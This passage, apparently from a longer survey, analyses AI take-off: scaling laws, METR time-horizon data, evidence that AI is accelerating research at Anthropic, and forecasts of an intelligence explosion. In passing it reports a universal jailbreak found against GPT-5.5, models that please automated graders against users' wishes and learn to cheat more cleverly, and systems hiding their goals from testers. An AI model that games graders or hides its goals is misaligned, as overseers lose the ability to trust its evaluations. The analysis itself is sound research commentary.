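Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short pauses. He represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5 per cent risk of death each year, but 170,000 deaths a day among roughly 8.2 billion people is a rate of about 0.76 per cent a year. If the risk from launching is 20 per cent, a year's wait has to reduce it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at the higher death rate. At the actual rate, a reduction of about 0.6 points is enough. The difference would shrink over a delay of several decades, as today's population aged.

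Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system with risk r fails with probability r. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, so that the average is 50 per cent. Passing one test lowers the average to about 20 per cent, and passing a second lowers it to about 12 per cent, even without any safety work between the tests. Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but less good at separating similar risks. If risks of 10 and 20 per cent seemed equally likely beforehand, a system would have to pass about twenty tests in a row to make the lower risk ten times as likely as the higher one. These figures apply only if the system cannot hide its goals from the testers.

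Critics thought *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* would encourage recklessness. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He replied in the paper's discussion that he would not defend this as the correct view overall, and that it was one part of a more complicated question. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a year's delay would do them very little harm. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that, if those generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction.

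The person who decides when to launch an AGI may care mostly about surviving to enjoy the benefits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that such a person should accept a higher risk than would be best for humanity. Better safety techniques could then increase the danger if they led someone to launch who would otherwise have waited.

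## How scaling since 2020 compares with the early picture

Omohundro, Goertzel and Armstrong all wanted people to finish examining one system before building the next. They assumed that developers could tell what each step had changed and could choose when to take another. Since 2020, progress has come from a handful of companies that train ever larger neural networks and usually start work on the next model before releasing the previous one.

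### Networks in place of written code

Yudkowsky's counter and Omohundro's proofs both depended on code that somebody could inspect. The developers of a language model write only a fairly short training program, which adjusts the network's weights so that the network predicts text better. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take more than five thousand years and reveal almost nothing about what the model could do.

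In 1965, Good described a machine with vast neural circuitry that people would only partly understand. This was closer to the AI systems scaled up since 2020 than the seed AI designs of decades later. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that faster computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe, and that warning has held up better than his own seed AI design.

### What scaling laws predict

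A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources spent on training it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured their *loss*, which is high when a model is bad at predicting text it has not seen. If developers divided their budget well between model size and data, the loss L fell with training compute C (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) roughly as

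L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The returns diminish severely but very regularly, so a company could train some small models, extend the trend, and estimate the loss of a far more expensive model before paying for it.

Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be about five times as large but train on only about twice as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but trained on more than four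 times as much text. The two used about the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released less than three years later, took about 2 × 10^25. Training compute thus grew roughly 4.5-fold a year, in line with the four- to fivefold rate that Epoch found for notable models from 2010 to 2024. By the 2020 formula, a year of such growth lowers the loss by only about 7 per cent.

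Nobody can tell from a model's loss what the model will be able to do. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. A developer with a scaling law knows how well the next model will predict text, but has to wait until the model exists to find out whether it can break into a computer.

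Since 2024 developers have also used compute in two newer ways. The first is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring results. The second is to have the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question, which uses more compute per answer. OpenAI's o1 combined the two in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted progress on four measures of ability. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models of this kind.

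Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a task like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How fast abilities have risen

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, has the model attempt each one several times, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took.

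*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports the first five figures below, which are METR estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the last figure from METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
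|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. Faisal gives METR's latest doubling time as 3.6 months.

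The longer horizons are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses the older tasks, treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable. The November update added longer tasks. METR also warns that its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can mark, and that its human testers lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the same work as a job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the testers were few and unrepresentative. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar when the main problem with these systems is reliability.

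The gap between tests and real work is large. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On OpenAI's own work, then, the tasks that agents complete half the time would take a person nearer two or three hours than a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

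The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126, and Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166. Epoch estimates the recent trend at 14 points a year. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam notes that the index has risen about five points with each doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's own figure.

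Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since topped the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Scores on individual tests have risen just as steeply. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, and by 2024 the best models solved over 90 per cent. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, appeared in January 2025, leading models scored below 10 per cent. Anthropic reports a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Critics dispute a fair number of the exam's official answers, so a perfect score may not be possible.

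Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these measures has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Chalmers had the same problem with his proportionality thesis. The objection is a good reason to distrust claims that the speed of progress has exactly doubled or that one model was a giant leap, but a much weaker reason to doubt that models now do work they could not do in 2023.

### A few rich companies in place of one small team

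Yudkowsky pictured an AI project as a group of programmers in one office, and Hanson imagined UberTool, a single firm that kept its best tools to itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than 100 million dollars. Cade was right in 1966 that the work would need an enormous effort by hired staff, though he expected governments to run it.

No company has stayed in front for long. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a typical leader stayed on top for seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Each advance has also been smaller than GPT-4's. This is much closer to Hanson's picture, in which information leaks, than to one project pulling away from everyone else. In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model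 was only three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Yudkowsky was partly right that the leading projects would be unusually aware of the danger, since Legg co-founded DeepMind, but that awareness did not make the field move slowly.

### Compute as the bottleneck

Many early writers feared a hardware overhang, but developers have used new chips as fast as they could get them. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the resulting lead in models at about seven months.

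A shortage of compute makes a sudden rise less likely, because the chips for each large step have to be manufactured first. It also makes a sharp improvement harder to interpret. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos may be due in large part to an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not keep repeating.

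There is still a kind of overhang, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text), while running the finished model takes about two. If a company trains a network on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, the same computers could run it on 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, enough for about 58,000 copies that each write 100 tokens a second without a break. The real number would be lower, since chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them. But a developer whose new model could do research would be able to run many copies of it on the day training ended, much as Sotala and Yampolskiy imagined.

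### Gradual release as a form of caution

In February 2023 Altman set out OpenAI's case for releasing models step by step in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and make rules. It also lets developers learn from real use, which can't be fully reproduced in a laboratory. Third, he argued that if powerful AI comes early, there is less spare compute in the world, so AI should then improve more slowly. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 2001, when he wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers became fast enough for it.

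The case for small steps is strong when the alternative is a company that works in secret for ten years and then switches on something far beyond anything the public has seen. Hundreds of millions of people used the models released since 2020, so nobody had to take the models' abilities on trust. Users also found weaknesses that the developers had missed.

But releasing an AI system also helps fund the next one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, rivals rushed out their own chatbots, and companies used revenue and investment to buy more chips. The hardware argument is weaker when the companies making that argument are also financing new data centres. Altman acknowledged that developers might one day need independent review before training a new system, and an agreement to limit the growth of compute.

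Society also needs enough time at each step. If task length doubles every four months, the tasks a model can do become 64 times as long in the two years it may take to pass a law. Gradual release gives people some warning, but it comes late because the companies already have better models than the ones the public can use. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. With fewer of Anthropic's internal models included, the figure was about 1.7.

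### Small steps that did not wait for understanding

Progress is incremental if each system is only somewhat more capable than the last. It is deliberate if people understand each step before taking the next, and would stop if they found something wrong. A climber who takes small steps in fog is moving incrementally, but he is moving deliberately only if he tests each foothold before putting his weight on it.

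Scaling since 2020 has mostly been incremental. One reading of Epoch's index in April 2026 suggested that Claude Mythos Preview brought eight months of progress in two, which would put it six months ahead of the trend. By comparison, AI Impacts' survey of past technologies counted only jumps of more than ten years.

Developers have also sometimes been deliberate about releasing models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while looking for misuse, and it later spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the general public in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. These decisions determined who could use a finished model and when, but they did not commit either company to delay training the next one.

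Later releases left less time for study. In 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and within six hours found a *universal jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's refusals in general. According to Transformer, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but released the model before the institute could verify the final version. In November 2026, the three largest American developers all released new flagship models within ten days.

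Developers also move on while known problems remain. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, Altman said that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with and would prioritise this in later releases. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi found a more serious fault in the model, which was very good at pleasing an automated grader even when this was not what the user wanted. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, developers have trained several generations of models without correcting a fault they could see in the first.

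Progress so far has been slow enough to allow more careful testing. With the length of tasks AI can do doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models at the end of a thorough three-month test could do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the tested model could. The results would be somewhat dated but still useful. Companies did not wait because one that stopped for three months would expect to lose its seven-week lead.

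### Which forecasts did well

Christiano's central prediction was that weaker but useful systems would come before any very powerful one, and the evidence so far supports it. Drexler was right that AI would take over AI research task by task, but he imagined many separate services, whereas companies sell a few general models.

Hanson was right that advances would spread quickly between rivals. He was less accurate in expecting those advances to come from many small insights rather than from a better architecture. Small insights have mattered, but nearly all the leading language models are based on the *transformer*, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The same network can write software, translate and prove theorems. This generality fits Yudkowsky's argument from the human brain better than it fits Hanson's picture.

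Yudkowsky's predictions that a small project would build powerful AI and suddenly take the lead have fared badly. He has been right, at least so far, that AI could become very capable without showing up in growth statistics. World output still grows by about 3 per cent a year, far below the 19 per cent that even Christiano's slow take-off requires.

Vinge's prediction of haste has come true, since companies and governments that publicly describe the danger have kept building AI. He also wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

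The record so far doesn't settle how hard a take-off would be, because that depends on what happens after AI passes the human level in general, and most of the record comes from before then. People who have seen the same evidence still disagree. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50. Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual rise, now thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His two views are compatible, since a rise can be smooth and still become very steep.

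## Whether AI now speeds up its own development

By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic, mainly by assisting people. Nobody yet knows whether that help will grow into the loop Good described, in which each generation of machines brings the next one sooner. AI companies hold most of the relevant data. METR, which has examined more of it than any other outside group, could not publish the part it found most informative.

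### Assistant, researcher and self-sustaining loop

AI can contribute to AI research in three ways. It can assist researchers, for example by writing code, while they decide what to do next. It can carry out whole pieces of research while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Or it can be part of a self-sustaining loop, in which each gain in ability speeds up research enough to bring the next gain sooner, even if the company developing it hires nobody and buys no more chips.

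Like the automated research that Drexler described, such a loop does not require a program that rewrites itself. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater use of AI is not in itself evidence of a loop, because the improvements from one cycle also have to add to the capacity for the next. A company that doubled its pace by giving every researcher an excellent assistant, then continued at that pace for ten years, would make twenty years of progress without an intelligence explosion.

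Naam divides the same range into five types. He thinks developers have made real progress on the first two, which are AI that makes staff more productive and powerful models that help train smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence yet of the more autonomous types, although the Chinese company Alibaba has made strong claims about them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic rates its internal research tasks by how much of the work its Claude models do. Claude "led" under 1 per cent of this work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, meaning that people supervised it only at a high level. The policy research group GovAI cites the August figure in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* as a sign of rapid automation. Naam reports that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of tasks, but Anthropic's graph shows none that AI completed on its own.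 Claude therefore mostly assists researchers, though it leads a growing share of the work under human direction.

Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges AI's contribution would affect the whole index. Rating error alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large. But the share of work that Claude leads doesn't show how much faster the research goes, since AI may have taken over tasks that were already quick.

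In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The intern seems to need a lot of help, since in OpenAI's own data people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

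Counts of code are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line of code is as useful and as concise as before. Others at METR dispute his conclusion.

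Suppose that a researcher spends half her time coding and half on everything else, and that every project needs both in the same proportion. If AI made coding instantaneous, she could complete twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. More projects alone therefore can't explain eight times as much code. She might be replacing other work with code, for example by running an experiment instead of thinking a question through, or she might be producing code that adds little. One reader of Kwa's note described something like the second case, in which his team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

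### What people say and what trials find

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. In May, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

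People may also be reporting how much faster they finish tasks rather than how much more valuable work they do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as having every technical employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, which the post considers very unlikely. Someone who finishes a side project in an hour instead of a day may honestly report a large speed-up, even if he would never have started the project without AI. In a METR survey published in May, participants reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

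Controlled trials have found much smaller effects. In METR's trial of early 2025, open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later retested some of the same developers with newer tools and estimated that they took 18 per cent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. It estimated that newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less time, and the confidence intervals for both groups include no effect. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were more likely to be missing from the later trial.

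Participants in the May survey estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 30 per cent in March 2025, around when the first trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the results do not contradict each other, but the difference is a good reason to discount self-reports. The trials have a different weakness, because they did not test Anthropic's researchers or its unreleased models.

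### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far about a whole company. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The investigators held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys.

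The published case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From this index, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

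METR had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely unless some input to research grew unusually fast. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI labour is the obvious remaining candidate, and the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration.

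This argument works partly by ruling out other causes, so it is weaker if it has missed any. A better training method could also speed up progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which people designed. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI's share has grown since then.

The result also depends on the method and on which models are compared. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, part of the doubling would come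 from Anthropic catching up.

METR lists further reasons its assessment might be wrong in either direction. The index consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. But the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended.

Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His full reply is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*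 (2026). His argument is reasonable for someone who fears a race, but it would also suit a company with trade secrets to protect, as he acknowledges.

Anthropic's own account in August shows why outside access matters. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Both statements were true, but people who read only the public one would have imagined a much smaller number.

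The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it (quoted by thezvi).

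### Working out AI's own contribution

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, used METR's two central figures to estimate how much faster AI alone makes progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the answer at 1.7. That matches a simple calculation. Let P be the total increase in pace and s the share of it due to AI. Separate speed-ups multiply, so AI's factor is

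P^s = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and all other causes together contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The two factors multiply to give 2. (Simply adding 80 per cent of the extra pace to the original pace would give 1.8.)

METR's other figures for the total pace give quite different answers:

| Total increase in pace | AI's factor if its share is 80% | AI's factor if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
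| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

If the figure of 1.4 from all developers' models is the better guide and AI accounts for half of it, then AI speeds up progress by less than a fifth. METR's central guess for this effect is about four times as large.

Lifland and colleagues also point out that speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because researchers also need computers for experiments. For example, if progress rises with the square root of labour when the stock of computers is fixed, making progress 1.7 times as fast requires about 2.9 times as much effective labour. By the same rule, staff who were really 12 times as productive would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above the range METR thought plausible.

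### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace would not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was still adding chips during METR's measurements. By the earlier returns equation, software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of computers only if r is above one. Epoch AI's estimates of r from past software research were about 0.8 for a leading chess program and 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought's 2025 work on the speed of a software explosion used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. On those assumptions, full automation of AI research had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. Because the estimates of r fall on both sides of one, they don't settle whether the loop would sustain itself.

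The evidence on computing power is no clearer. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used data from four AI companies to estimate whether research labour can replace experiments. In one model it can, so a huge supply of AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on the same chips. The other model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, labour and compute are complements, so a shortage of chips would soon limit what extra researchers could achieve. The data were too limited to decide between the two models.

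Phil Trammell describes a separate limit in a July 2026 Epoch AI report, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites. He argues that even after AI has automated research, limits on how much of the work can run in parallel could delay a singularity. If a problem depends on the result of an earlier one, even a million copies of a researcher have to wait for that result before starting.

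METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. It is not confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI raises effective research effort by 4 per cent, and a 10 per cent increase in effort improves AI by 5 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. An initial gain of 100 units brings another 20, then 4, and so on, for a total of 125. At a strength of 1 or more, the successive gains would not shrink. By their rough calculation, current loops are still below that threshold.

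Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its current strength, k, between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where the threshold is 1. If its gains return quickly, a loop multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − k), so Naam's range implies that AI adds roughly 11 to 25 per cent. The higher estimate, a factor of 1.7, implies a k of about 0.41, and the loop would then have to become only about 2.4 times as strong to sustain itself. If gains take time to return, the loop is stronger than the current pace implies. Even the higher estimate does not mean that an explosion has begun, but it puts the loop much closer to the threshold than Naam's does.

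Naam is sceptical partly because of OpenAI's record of real research tasks. Its models succeeded without human help on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and the length of task they could complete reliably barely changed over the first seven months of 2026. By contrast, extrapolating from benchmarks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, which are about 16 times as long. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

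These data are strong evidence against the claim that AI can already do research alone. An agent that has an 86 per cent chance of getting each step right and never notices its mistakes will complete ten steps in a row only 22 per cent of the time, and forty steps about once in 400 attempts. The data are weaker evidence against a large speed-up from assistance, because an assistant that needs correcting every quarter of an hour can still save a researcher most of the day. METR was told that AI mainly helps at Anthropic as this kind of assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

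Autonomous AI may also need to choose good research directions, a skill researchers call "taste". According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks taste may matter less than it seems, because new paradigms such as the transformer come years apart and most progress between them is incremental work that Claude does well. That makes continued acceleration plausible within the current paradigm. If progress came to depend on finding the next paradigm, that would be the slowest step, and AI without taste would speed up only the other work.

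### The September paper and the November forecasts

On 28 September 2026, GovAI published a paper whose authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Because Pachocki and Clark work at companies that are automating their own research, critics cannot dismiss the paper as the work of outsiders. GovAI warns in its summary that an intelligence explosion could compress years of AI progress into months or less.

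Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. They argue that companies could run enough copies of an AI researcher to equal millions, and that this workforce would grow as it designed better successors. They say preliminary evidence suggests this could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation. That remains uncertain, because a thousandfold increase in labour would transform research only if labour can replace experiments.

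They ask governments to start by finding out what is happening. Auditors inside the companies would supervise the work, and companies would have to report how much research they had automated, how fast AI was improving and whether AI was making high-stakes research decisions. The request makes sense even for a sceptic, because it would produce data that both sides lack.

The METR report led several forecasters to expect automation much sooner. Lifland and colleagues now all think that an AI researcher better than the best humans will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They count an AI as better when a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

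They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating recent progress with no further acceleration gives the middle or end of 2027, and extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their detailed model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up. Most of these methods depend on data from the same company over the same few months, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent sources would be.

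The detailed model also performed badly. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had produced a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Keeping only the histories that fit makes sense if the model was right and an unlikely event occurred, but if the model was wrong, the surviving histories may be wrong too. The group says it has not worked out why the model failed.

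Its forecasts have shifted substantially, both later and earlier. In December 2025 the group put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, and Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but changes this large within a year suggest that the evidence constrains the dates only loosely.

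In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, too, warns that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months on the current path. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, is less certain about the timing. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below one half, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to that had happened by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

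Naam also expects very rapid progress, and superhuman performance in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. He doubts that this will lead to general superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project mostly about how strong and broad the loop is. He acknowledges that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

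### Which measurements would separate the two views

The most direct test of AI's value as an assistant is to have the same researchers work with and without it. The Decoder reports that METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative. A company could randomly assign comparable projects to teams with its newest model, last year's model or no model. This would replace the guess of 80 per cent with a measurement, but it would slow the company down somewhat, and a team without AI might still benefit from tools that other teams had built with it.

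*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI has automated, so better scores would not settle whether AI now speeds up its own development. OpenAI's record of tasks completed without help is a closer measure of that automation. If the 15-minute figure rose to several days while people intervened less, Naam would lose his main evidence. If the figure stayed low while benchmark scores kept rising, the forecasts for 2027 would look much too early.

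To test whether the loop sustains itself, outsiders would also need to know how fast software improves on a fixed amount of research compute. Steady acceleration would suggest that r is above one, while a burst that faded would suggest a bottleneck. Companies already record much of the data needed for this test but keep it secret.

Repeating METR's study would also help, though perhaps not soon enough. Suppose that AI made no difference to Anthropic's pace in October 2025, that the company then made as much progress as would have taken two years at its earlier pace, and that AI now multiplies its pace by 1.7. At least three simple assumptions fit those figures.

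| What happens to AI's contribution | Pace after one more year | Pace after two more years |
|---|---|---|
| It has reached its ceiling | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| It adds 0.35 to the pace for each year's worth of progress | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| It multiplies the pace by 1.7 for every two years' worth of progress | 3.1 | 17 |

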